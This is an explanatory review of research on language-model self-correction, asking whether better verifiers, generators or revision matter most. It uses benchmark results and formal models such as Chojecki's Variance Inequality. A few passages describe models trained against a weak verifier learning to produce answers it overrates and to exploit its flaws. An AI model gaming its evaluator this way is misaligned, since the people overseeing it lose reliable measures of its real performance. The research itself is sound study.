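# Does a Better Verifier Improve LLM Self-Correction More Than a Better Generator or Better Reflection?

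## How a language model checks and revises its own work

In self-correction, a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question or attempts a task, something judges the answer, and the model then revises it or tries again. Developers use such loops for mathematics, programming, question answering and writing. The loops often work without retraining the model, but they require extra computation. Researchers disagree about which part of the loop most limits the results. Some think it is the judging step, in which case improving the judge should help more than improving how the model writes or revises answers.

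*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a model correcting its own answer. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how much Christina would spend on gift bags for a party. She invites 16 friends, needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them will not come, and pays $2 a bag. The model subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, so it discounted the same people twice and answered $18. When asked to review its answer and find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake, multiplied 16 by 0.75, and reached the correct answer of $24.

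### The parts of the loop

The *generator* is the model, or the role a model plays, that writes the first answer, here $18. The *verifier* is whatever judges an answer right or wrong. Its decision to accept or reject the answer is the *verdict*, and any explanation it gives the reviser of what is wrong is *feedback*. *Reflection* is text in which a model reviews its own earlier answer and considers changing it. These distinctions matter even in the gift-bag case, where the verdict was right and the revision succeeded but the feedback was muddled. GPT-3.5 called it a mistake to say that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, but the problem states this.

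GPT-3.5 played every role there. In other loops, the verdict comes from a second model, a program that runs the code, or a database. In experiments, researchers often imitate a perfect verifier by using an *oracle verdict*, which comes from the answer key.

A verdict also has more than one use. It can trigger a retry without any explanation. It can also select among samples, where the generator writes several answers and the verifier picks one without revision. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, calls this generate-and-rank and treats it as an approach that competes with self-correction. A verdict can come with feedback that guides a revision. Developers can also use verdicts as a training signal, for example by keeping only the feedback that led to a successful revision and training a model on it.

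Five rates describe a single pass through the loop. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions, and the loop leaves every accepted answer unchanged.

| Rate | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy (a) | share of first answers that are correct | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Detection rate (r) | share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| False-alarm rate (f) | share of correct answers that the verifier rejects | 6 of 60 (10%) |
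| Repair rate (q) | share of rejected wrong answers that become correct after revision | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Damage rate (d) | share of rejected correct answers that become wrong after revision | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The loop corrected 18 wrong answers, made 3 correct answers wrong, and ended with 75 correct. The verifier rejected 36 answers, of which 30 were wrong, so its *precision of rejection* was 83%. Of the 25 answers still wrong at the end, the verifier missed 10, the reviser failed to fix 12, and 3 had been correct before the loop changed them. Many experiments record only the answers before and after the loop. From those records, a reader could tell that 18 of 40 wrong answers became correct, but not how many of the other 22 the verifier missed and how many the reviser failed to fix.

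### The dispute of 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was one of two systems that made the idea popular. One model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds, with no training and only a few worked examples in each prompt. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The large gains came on tasks such as reversing the sentiment of a review or writing a sentence that uses a long list of given words. On school arithmetic, GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, and the stronger GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model's judgement of its own answers was plainly at fault, because ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

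Madaan and colleagues then used the answer key to send only wrong answers on to revision. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 68.9% and GPT-4's to 93.8%, but even with perfect detection, both models repaired only about 13% of their wrong answers. In a sample of 35 failed cases from arithmetic and code optimization, the feedback misplaced the error in 33% and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the remaining 6%, the reviser applied good feedback incorrectly. Most of these failures therefore came from bad advice about the fix, which a more accurate accept-or-reject decision would not have corrected. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, often repeated its old output even when the researchers supplied the correct feedback.

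*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses an Actor to attempt the task, an Evaluator to score the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model to turn a failing score into a few sentences of advice, which the Actor reads before its next try. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator compared answers with the answer key. On programming tasks, the model had no key and instead ran up to six tests that it wrote itself. With Reflexion, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set.

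The tests were much less reliable on MBPP than on HumanEval. Among programs that passed their own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Among MBPP programs that failed their tests, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues also tested the system on 50 hard Rust problems, removing one part at a time. The model alone solved 60%, reflection without tests 52%, tests without reflection 60%, and the full system 68%. Neither reflection nor tests improved on the model alone unless they were combined, but the evidence is thin because each 8-point difference is only four problems.

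Huang and colleagues tested how much of these gains remained without the answer key. They prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, they used the key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct, which fixes the detection rate at 100% and the false-alarm rate at zero. In the other, the model chose whether to keep its answer without the key. They used GSM8K (school arithmetic), CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options per question) and HotpotQA.

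| Accuracy (%) | First answer | With oracle verdict | Unaided, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every accuracy gain from self-correction with an oracle became a loss without one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed correct answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. In one example, Terry eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly calculated that a 30-day supply costs $75, but when asked to find problems with its answer, it halved the cost to $37.50.

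The oracle column also needs careful reading, because most of the gain came from the answer key. After a wrong answer on a five-option question, a program that guessed among the other four options without repeating itself would find the right one within two tries half the time. That alone would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

Huang and colleagues found another weakness in the word-list task from *Self-Refine*. The generator prompt did not clearly require all the words, but the feedback prompt included a question about which were missing. When they stated the requirement in the generator prompt, the first answer covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Part of the reported gain had therefore come from a weak generator prompt.

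Some of the losses came from the reviewing prompt. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argued that asking a model to "find problems" implies there is an error and pushes the model to abandon a correct answer. They used neutral wording and set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA then no longer collapsed, and at best it rose from 75.92% to 76.49%. This shows that unaided revision doesn't always do harm, though the gain was only about seven questions in 1,221.

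Kamoi and colleagues sorted the wider literature by the same two flaws, oracle information and weak first prompts. They found no study in which a model reliably improved its answers using feedback it had produced through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is much easier than answering. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside tools, such as a program that runs the code, and after fine-tuning (further training), often on more than 100,000 examples. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing feedback, since models revise well when the feedback is reliable.

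The bottleneck in the survey is feedback, which includes finding the error and saying what to do about it, as well as judging whether the answer is correct. The finding therefore supports a better verifier only if "verifier" also covers that explanation.

### When unaided revision helps: results from 2026

Earlier models generally failed to correct themselves, but newer models' success depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no tools or answer key. Pooled across the models, revision improved results on every benchmark. The clearest case was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula holds. Such an assignment is hard to find but can be checked mechanically. On SAT, revision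 removed about 66% of first-attempt errors on average and raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%. It changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on benchmarks whose answers are harder to check.

They also had two other models rate how easy 23 kinds of reasoning puzzle are to check. Puzzles rated easier to check tended to show larger average gains from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the same order). The SAT result has two limitations. The second prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one and the first did not, which raises the earlier objection about uneven prompts. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with using the same computation for extra samples.

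A higher score after self-correction does not always show that a model judges its own answers well. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%. It changed 17 of its 27 correct answers to wrong ones and fixed 30 of its 173 wrong answers. It was more than three times as likely to spoil a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, but its score rose because it started with far more wrong answers than correct ones.

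A model that is better at recognizing its errors is not always better at correcting them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave older models their own wrong answers to school arithmetic problems and used separate prompts to test whether they could recognize the errors and whether they could correct them. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors and corrected 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% but corrected 29%, presumably by solving the problems again. A model can therefore correct an answer that it would have judged to be right. Because Li tested only wrong answers, the results do not show how many correct answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

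The largest count of how often revision corrects wrong answers and spoils correct ones comes from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, which covered 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download). Unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Two Llama models, each of which corrected 35% of its wrong answers, show why revision is riskier when the first attempt is good. The small one, on GSM8K, spoiled 19% of its correct answers but still gained 25.5 points because it had started at 17% accuracy. The large one, on BoolQ, spoiled only 5% but lost accuracy because it had 2,921 correct answers to spoil and 349 wrong ones to correct.

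Zhang also tried a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate blocked the useful revisions and left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on fresh examples.

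## The argument that verification is the limiting step

Zhang's gate turned the loss from revision into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ just by choosing which answers to revise. Such cases make it plausible that judging limits self-correction. The general argument has three premises: a loop can act only on errors that its verifier rejects, a model that judges its own work has the same blind spots that led to its errors, and judging is easier to improve than solving.

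### The three premises

In the earlier example of 100 questions, even a perfect reviser could not have fixed the 10 wrong answers that the verifier accepted, because it never received them. The same limit applies to agents that rewrite themselves. A University of Cambridge blog post, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), describes coding agents that edit their own code, run a test suite, keep the version that passes more tests, and repeat. Such an agent cannot favour a better version unless the improvement shows up in the test results.

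*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) estimates how much gain is lost when a weak verifier picks the best of many samples. In its simulation, a verifier whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality obtained 50.2% of a perfect verifier's gain from 4,096 samples. The weak verifier roughly halved the gain at any number of samples, but the gain still grew with more samples. A weak verifier is more harmful when a model trains against it for a long time. True quality rises at first, then falls as the model learns to produce answers that the verifier overrates.

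A loop that redoes every answer can fix errors it never detected, as Claude 3 Haiku probably did in Li's tests, so the premise that errors must be detected first does not always hold. The premise also doesn't establish how many rejected answers the reviser can fix. Even with perfect detection, the models that Madaan and colleagues tested fixed few of their wrong answers on school arithmetic.

There is good evidence that models leave errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's, though this blind spot may be easier to remove than the argument implies. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in both places and found an average blind spot of 64.5%, with 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Inserting a marker that normally introduces a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training, so these models could recognize the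 errors but did not start checking for them.

Using a different model as the judge does not always help. On the mathematics problems in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a stronger verifier from another model family improved answer selection by 3.5 percentage points over the generator's own choices, while a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse.

The last premise is that a developer can add a compiler, a test suite, a database or several extra judges to the verifying side without the expense of retraining the generator. Researchers often support this premise with evidence that checking is easier than solving. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models choosing among sampled answers typically did better than models simply answering. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work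 that disputes how general this is. In some of that work, models were often no better at telling their good answers from their bad ones than at writing a good answer.

However, better checking may not help on a task that is easy to check. If a program already checks every answer perfectly, a better verifier can't improve the results. Showing that verification is the limiting step requires evidence of how many resources it takes to improve the verifier or the generator by a given amount, and how much each improvement adds to the final score.

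### Chojecki's Variance Inequality

Chojecki (2025) gives the strongest formal version of the argument in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*. He advises developers whose training has stopped producing gains to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator".

He models a loop in which a generator produces a batch of answers, a verifier scores them, and an updater changes the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. The system's state includes the model's weights and the text in its context window, so a loop such as Reflexion updates the state when it adds advice to the prompt, even though the weights stay the same. The aim is to raise the system's true score on a fixed set of tests, but the loop can use only the verifier's scores.

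A verifier is necessary in this model. If it gives every answer the same score, the average update is zero, so the system does not systematically improve.

To find out when the system does improve, let g be the gradient of the true score, which is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Chojecki writes the loop's actual update, u, as a sum of four parts:

u = ρg + generation noise + verification noise + b

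- The alignment, ρ, measures how well the verifier's scores agree with the true score, and so how far the average update points in the right direction.
- Generation noise is random variation that comes from which tasks and answers the loop happens to sample.
- Verification noise is random error in the verifier's scores.
- The bias, b, is a systematic push in a wrong direction.

Each kind of noise has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared length of g divided by the variance of that noise. SNR(G) is the generator's ratio and SNR(V) the verifier's. The derivation assumes that b is negligible, that both kinds of noise average to zero, and that they are uncorrelated with each other and with g. It then takes four steps:

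1. The loop changes the state by ηu, where η is the step size.
2. The true score rises by about η times the overlap between g and u, minus a penalty of at most (η²L/2)|u|². L is a limit on the curvature of the score, meaning how quickly its slope changes.
3. On average, the noise cancels out of the first term, leaving ηρ|g|². It does not cancel out of the penalty, which depends on the square of the update and so includes both noise variances.
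4. The score rises on average if the first term is larger than the penalty. Dividing both by η|g|² gives the Variance Inequality:

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))

This condition is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Rearranging it gives a corollary that Chojecki calls verifier SNR dominance. If the alignment is positive and the step is small enough, the system improves on average whenever SNR(V) exceeds some finite threshold. The maximum step size depends on SNR(G), so a noisier generator requires smaller steps.

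The numbers below are invented to show how the inequality works. At the start, the alignment is 0.5, ηL is 0.1, and each noise variance is six times the squared length of g.

| Change from the starting point | Left side (ρ) | Right side | Improvement guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.61 | No |
| Halve the verification noise variance | 0.50 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Halve the generation noise variance | 0.50 | 0.46 | Yes |
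| Halve the step size | 0.50 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Remove all verification noise, but let alignment fall to zero | 0.00 | 0.30 | No |

### Does the inequality support the advice?

Halving either kind of noise has the same effect in the table because the two are interchangeable in the inequality. Swapping the labels in the corollary would equally prove "generator SNR dominance". Chojecki acknowledges this symmetry and bases the advice on a practical judgement that raising SNR(V), using tools or extra judges, is "typically easier" because generators are often inherently random. The informal argument rests on the same premise, which the mathematics does not establish. Chojecki does not estimate either ratio for a real system.

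The inequality gives a reason to reduce whichever noise is larger. At the step size that maximizes the guaranteed gain, that gain is proportional to ρ² divided by the bracketed sum. If the alignment is 0.5, the generation noise term is 10 and the verification noise term is 1, removing all the verification noise would raise the guaranteed gain by about 10%, while halving the generation noise would raise it by 80%. Consistent with this, Chojecki writes that with near-perfect verifiers, such as the rules of Go or a proof checker, the remaining limits are curvature and generator noise.

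Sampling more answers before each update is another general way to reduce generation noise. Averaging over twice as many independent samples halves the variance from sampling but requires more computation. Whether this takes more resources than a better verifier depends on the task.

"Generator noise" also refers narrowly to how much the update varies from one batch of samples to the next, whereas a developer choosing between two generators usually cares about first-attempt accuracy. A generator that always gave the same wrong answer would add little sampling noise, but the verifier would have no correct answer to reward. The inequality therefore does not compare a better verifier with a more accurate generator.

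If alignment is positive and bias is negligible, a small enough step makes improvement possible at any finite level of noise in the generator or verifier. Smaller steps cannot compensate for a verifier that systematically favours wrong answers, because the inequality fails at every step size when alignment is zero or negative. A large bias is just as serious because it can reverse the average direction of the update. Chojecki's theorem excludes that case by assumption.

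Systematic error is therefore a better reason than noise to worry about the verifier, but reducing noise will not remove it. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own arithmetic, so its verdicts were very consistent but almost useless for catching mistakes.

Chojecki's explanation of why self-judgement fails does not deal with this problem. His Hallucination Barrier corollary assumes that a model judging itself has alignment close to 1 and that its judgements are as noisy as its answers. Elsewhere he says that such a verifier has the same blind spots as the generator. Blind spots are systematic errors, so they should lower the alignment or add bias. The two explanations imply different remedies. Asking the same model several times and averaging its verdicts will help with noise, but a shared blind spot requires a different judge, a tool or a prompt that makes the model check.

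The same distinction limits what groups of judges can do. Chojecki proves that averaging M judges divides the verification noise variance by M if their errors are independent and average to zero. Models trained on similar data are unlikely to meet that condition. If the correlation between any two judges' errors were 0.5, even a hundred judges would cut the variance only by about half, and averaging would not reduce any error they all shared. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure, which they call the consensus trap, in training that treats the majority answer as correct. As the model's answers become more consistent, they lose variety and the model's confidence in its systematic errors rises.

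Alignment can also fall during training. Chojecki models it as falling faster with larger updates, as the system learns to exploit flaws in the verifier. He presents this model as a heuristic and recommends periodically renewing the verifier with human data, stronger teachers or better checks.

The theorem is also limited to small changes in a system's state, with the score averaged over a set of tests. But in the gift-bag example, GPT-3.5 replaced $18 with $24 in one step. Whether such revisions help depends on how often the reviser fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones, and neither rate appears in the inequality. Comparing ways to improve a one-round loop requires a separate accuracy formula that includes both rates.

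### Guarantees that depend on the generator

Two other theoretical results are closer to an ordinary self-correction loop. In both, a verifier accepts or rejects steps without explanation while a generator solves a problem, and the generator tries again after a rejection. Both show that a verifier can make a weak generator much more reliable, but only if the generator can sometimes produce a correct step.

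In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that learns to check each step of a solution given the steps before it. If the verifier rejects a set number of attempts at a step, the system answers "I don't know". On a share γ of the problems, the generator must have at least probability α of producing a correct next step whenever the previous steps are correct. Several generators can meet this requirement together if at least one reaches α at each step, so one might handle the algebra and another the geometry.

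If α is 50% and a solution takes ten steps, a generator that only just meets the standard would complete about one solution in a thousand on its own. With a perfect verifier and up to 14 attempts per step, it would complete more than 99%.

The guarantee for a learned verifier limits wrong answers and non-answers separately. With high probability over the training process, the system gives an incorrect solution on at most a fraction ε_s of problems, where ε_s reflects the verifier's tendency to accept wrong steps. It answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ, where ε_c reflects the verifier's tendency to reject correct steps and δ is a small allowance for bad luck. The 1 − γ term depends only on the generator. If the generator meets the standard on 70% of problems, the guarantee still allows the system to answer "I don't know" on the other 30%, however good the verifier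 is.

The result also depends on strong assumptions about the verifier. A perfect verifier must exist among the candidates that the learning method considers, and an expert or equivalent source must label the training steps. Since the generator must always be able to continue from a step that counts as correct, the labels must reflect both whether the step is logically valid and whether it leads towards a solution.

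Balcan and colleagues also show that a verifier's training should include its own interactions with the generator. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, the generator may propose a kind of wrong step that never appears in examples collected with a perfect verifier. The researchers construct a case where a verifier trained only on such examples must either reject correct steps often or accept far more wrong ones than a verifier trained interactively. A verifier that works well with one generator may therefore work less well with another.

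*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simpler loop. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.) One model both proposes and judges each step, and if it rejects a step, it tries again from the same point. The analysis assumes the model proposes a correct step with a fixed probability μ, strictly between 0 and 1, and can retry without limit. Once it accepts a wrong step, it cannot recover.

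Their theorem states that checking improves accuracy if and only if the verifier's two error rates, the share of correct steps it rejects and the share of wrong steps it accepts, add up to less than 1. The first is the false-alarm rate, f, and the second is 1 − r, where r is the detection rate. The verifier must therefore reject a larger share of wrong steps than of correct ones, which is a weak requirement.

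The reason is that retries continue until the verifier accepts something, so only the mix of accepted steps matters:

probability that an accepted step is correct = μ(1 − f) / [μ(1 − f) + (1 − μ)(1 − r)]

In an example that Yu and colleagues plot, the generator is right 80% of the time, and the verifier rejects 30% of correct steps and accepts 20% of wrong ones. By the formula, 93% of accepted steps are correct, which raises accuracy on a ten-step problem from 11% to 50%. Again, improving either the verifier or the generator can have the same effect. Halving the share of wrong steps accepted, from 20% to 10%, would raise the accuracy of accepted steps to about 97%, and so would raising the generator's accuracy from 80% to 89%.

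False alarms also use up computation. The ten-step problem takes about 17 proposals on average, but about 28 if the verifier rejects 60% of correct steps. Yu and colleagues conclude that when computation is limited, rejecting correct steps is worse than accepting wrong ones. Balcan and colleagues put more weight on not accepting wrong steps, because their system can decline to answer and they have in mind high-stakes uses such as medicine.

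The bar is this low only if retries are as good as first attempts. In practice, a rejection may indicate that the step is hard for the model, in which case later attempts are less likely to succeed. Yu and colleagues derive a stricter condition for this case. If the chance of proposing and accepting a correct step falls by up to 10% with each retry, and the other figures stay the same, their guarantee requires an initial false-alarm rate below about 14%. The verifier in the example would not meet this condition, although it might still help. The limit becomes stricter as the generator's first-attempt accuracy rises, because there are fewer wrong steps to catch.

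They also trained very small models, with 1 million to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking and retrying generally helped on the harder problems within the training range, except for the smallest models. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, then raised accuracy on these harder multiplication problems. But it did not improve the verifier overall, because the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones.

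Learning to verify also improved the generator. On multiplication, models with 1 million and 4 million parameters became much more accurate after training on correct-or-incorrect labels, even when they didn't check their answers during the test. So when one model both generates and verifies, training it to verify can raise the final score even if its verdicts contribute nothing.

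## How to compare a better verifier with a better generator or better repair

A single round of correction changes accuracy in two ways. The loop loses a correct first answer if the verifier rejects it and the reviser then spoils it, which happens to a share *fd* of correct answers. It gains a correct answer if the verifier rejects a wrong one and the reviser repairs it, which happens to a share *rq* of wrong answers. If the loop leaves accepted answers alone, final accuracy (a′) is:

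a′ = a(1 − fd) + (1 − a)rq

In the earlier example of 100 questions, 57 of the 60 correct first answers stayed correct and the reviser repaired 18 wrong ones, which gives 75 correct final answers.

The formula holds exactly as long as all five rates come from the same set of answers. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula, while *Correction and Corruption* (Zhang and Reitich, 2026) combines detection and repair into one rate, and false alarms and damage into another. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a similar identity, which predicted an error rate of 4.5% on one chemistry task; the observed rate was 4%.

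### What one point of each rate is worth

The table shows how much final accuracy rises when one rate improves by a percentage point and the others stay fixed. The last column uses invented rates: a = 50%, r = 60%, q = 50%, f = 10% and d = 50%.

| One-point improvement | Gain in final accuracy | In the example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher first-attempt accuracy (a) | 1 − rq − fd | 0.65 |
| Higher detection rate (r) | (1 − a)q | 0.25 |
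| Higher repair rate (q) | (1 − a)r | 0.30 |
| Lower false-alarm rate (f) | ad | 0.25 |
| Lower damage rate (d) | af | 0.05 |

Raising first-answer accuracy by one point raises final accuracy by less than one point, because the self-correction loop would have fixed some of the original errors anyway and will change some of the new correct answers to wrong ones.

A one-point gain in the detection rate r leads to more repaired answers than a one-point gain in the repair rate q exactly when q is greater than r, because the number of repaired answers depends on the product of the two rates. If both gains take the same effort, it is better to improve the lower rate, which is repair in the example.

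Without any improvement, the example loop ends at 62.5% accuracy. Perfect verdicts (r = 100%, f = 0) would raise this to 75%, and perfect repair (q = 100%) to 77.5%. Raising first-attempt accuracy from 50% to 75% would give 78.75%. These figures are calculated from made-up rates, and other rates could change the order.

Perfecting both verdicts and repair would bring the example to 100%, a gain of 37.5 points, although the separate gains add up to only 27.5. The other 10 points come from errors that the old verifier missed and the old reviser could not have fixed, so correcting them requires both improvements.

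False alarms matter more as the generator improves. If first-attempt accuracy in the example were 90%, removing a point of false alarms would help nine times as much as adding a point of detection. The loop helps only if (1 − a)rq exceeds afd or, equivalently, if the precision of rejection exceeds d/(q + d). Reitich calculates that the share of wrong answers corrected must be more than three times the share of correct answers spoiled when first-attempt accuracy is 75%, and more than 19 times when it is 95%.

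### Choosing a unit

A claim that a better verifier brings "more gain" needs a unit of measurement. Percentage points are a poor unit when the rates being compared have different starting values. Raising detection from 60% to 61% and raising it from 98% to 99% are both one-point changes, but the second removes half of the remaining misses and may be much harder to achieve.

Another method is to compare equal proportional reductions in each shortfall. In the example, halving the shortfall in first-attempt accuracy would add 16.25 points, compared with 7.5 for repair, 5 for detection and 1.25 for false alarms. A one-point improvement in detection adds as much as a one-point improvement in false alarms, but halving the shortfall in detection adds four times as much because that shortfall is four times as large.

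Gain per dollar or per unit of computation is the useful measure for a developer with a budget. In the example, one point of first-attempt accuracy is worth 2.6 points of detection, so spending on detection is the better choice only if the money that buys one point of first-attempt accuracy would buy more than 2.6 points of detection. A developer can test the premise that verifiers are cheaper to improve by measuring what each improvement costs.

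How much computation each method uses depends on what one counts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared step-by-step verification with majority voting, which samples several answers and keeps the most common. The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Running the verifier once took as much computation as sampling about 8 answers if one counts only the text the models wrote, and about 19 if one also counts the text they read. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the results did not establish whether their accuracy differed.

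Some users also care more about spoiled answers than about missed repairs. Zhang proposes a score that adds the repairs, subtracts the spoiled answers multiplied by a weight λ, and subtracts a penalty for the extra computation. In the example, repairs add 15 points and spoiled answers remove 2.5, so the loop is worth running only if λ is below 6, even with no penalty for computation. Zhang's experiments set λ to 1 and leave out the computation penalty.

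### Repeated rounds

The value of a better first answer shrinks if the loop runs several times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the chance of keeping a correct answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one stay the same in every round. In the notation used here, these chances are 1 − fd and rq. Accuracy after t rounds is then:

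a_t = C − α^t(C − a), where C = rq/(rq + fd) and α = 1 − fd − rq

Accuracy rises towards C over repeated rounds, or falls towards it if the first answers were more accurate than C. C does not depend on first-attempt accuracy. In the example, C is about 86%, and each round closes 35% of the remaining distance, so a generator's 25-point lead over another shrinks to 16 points after one round and 3 after five. With perfect verdicts, fd is zero and C is 100%.

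Yang and colleagues estimated the two chances from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds of revision, for selected combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The researchers also planted correct and wrong first answers to set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy at values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. The models revised by answering the question again, without a separate verdict on the earlier answer, so the tests support the formula but do not separate the effects of detection and repair.

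The ceiling of 100% is much less plausible, because it requires every wrong answer to have a real chance of repair in every round. Li's results on school arithmetic suggest that the constant-chance assumption fits some models better than others. GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its errors in one attempt. At that rate, three independent attempts would correct 61%, and a three-round procedure corrected 68%. DeepSeek corrected 17% in one attempt, which implies 42% after three, but the three-round procedure corrected only 20%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and DeepSeek had only 30 errors.

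### Experiments that separate the parts

A fair test needs the same questions, the same scoring rule and a record of each answer before and after revision. Totals alone are not enough, as Reitich shows with Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-4. On 200 arithmetic problems, one round of unaided revision reduced the number of correct answers from 191 to 183, but GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers. In the oracle condition, the loop never revised a correct answer, so the rise from 191 to 195 means GPT-4 fixed exactly four of its nine errors.

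Replacing the verifier's verdicts with oracle verdicts, while keeping the generator and reviser the same, measures the most that better verdicts could add. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models on 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, telling each model only whether its first answer was right or wrong.

| Model | First answer (%) | Unaided revision (%) | With oracle verdict (%) | Wrong answers repaired with oracle verdict (%) |
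|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2 |

Perfect verdicts improved on these models' first answers by 2.6 to 6.4 points. A program that ruled out the rejected option and guessed among the other three would have repaired 33.3% of the errors. Mistral and Llama did much worse, GPT-4o matched it, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1, the fifth model, did slightly better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 41.3%. For most of these models, repair would still have limited the result with a perfect verifier. Tao and colleagues likewise conclude that neither detecting errors nor correcting them is always the bottleneck. Every oracle test on multiple-choice questions should include a guessing baseline like theirs.

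The next experiment changes only the reviser and keeps the first answers and verdicts. It also needs a control in which the new reviser answers every question from scratch, because a strong reviser may ignore the old answer and solve the problem again. Reitich ran a related test with two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral alone solved 34.6%. After reading Llama's worked solutions, it solved 85.2%, correcting 263 of its 327 errors. But Llama alone solved 83.8%, so Mistral may have gained mostly by copying. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Without the solo scores, a reader could mistake access to a better generator for better repair.

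Changing only the generator is harder to interpret, because the new generator makes different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. They sampled 64 answers per problem, discarded those the verifier rejected and measured the accuracy of the rest, so their results follow the formula for sampling until acceptance rather than the one for revision. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B before verification. With GPT-4o verifying both, the lead shrank to 2.5 points, partly because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch.

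Finally, the methods being compared must use the same total computation. A loop that answers, criticizes and rewrites generates far more text than a single answer, and that text could instead have gone to additional sampled answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. It counted all the text each method generated, including critiques, and compared the method with majority voting that generated the same amount.

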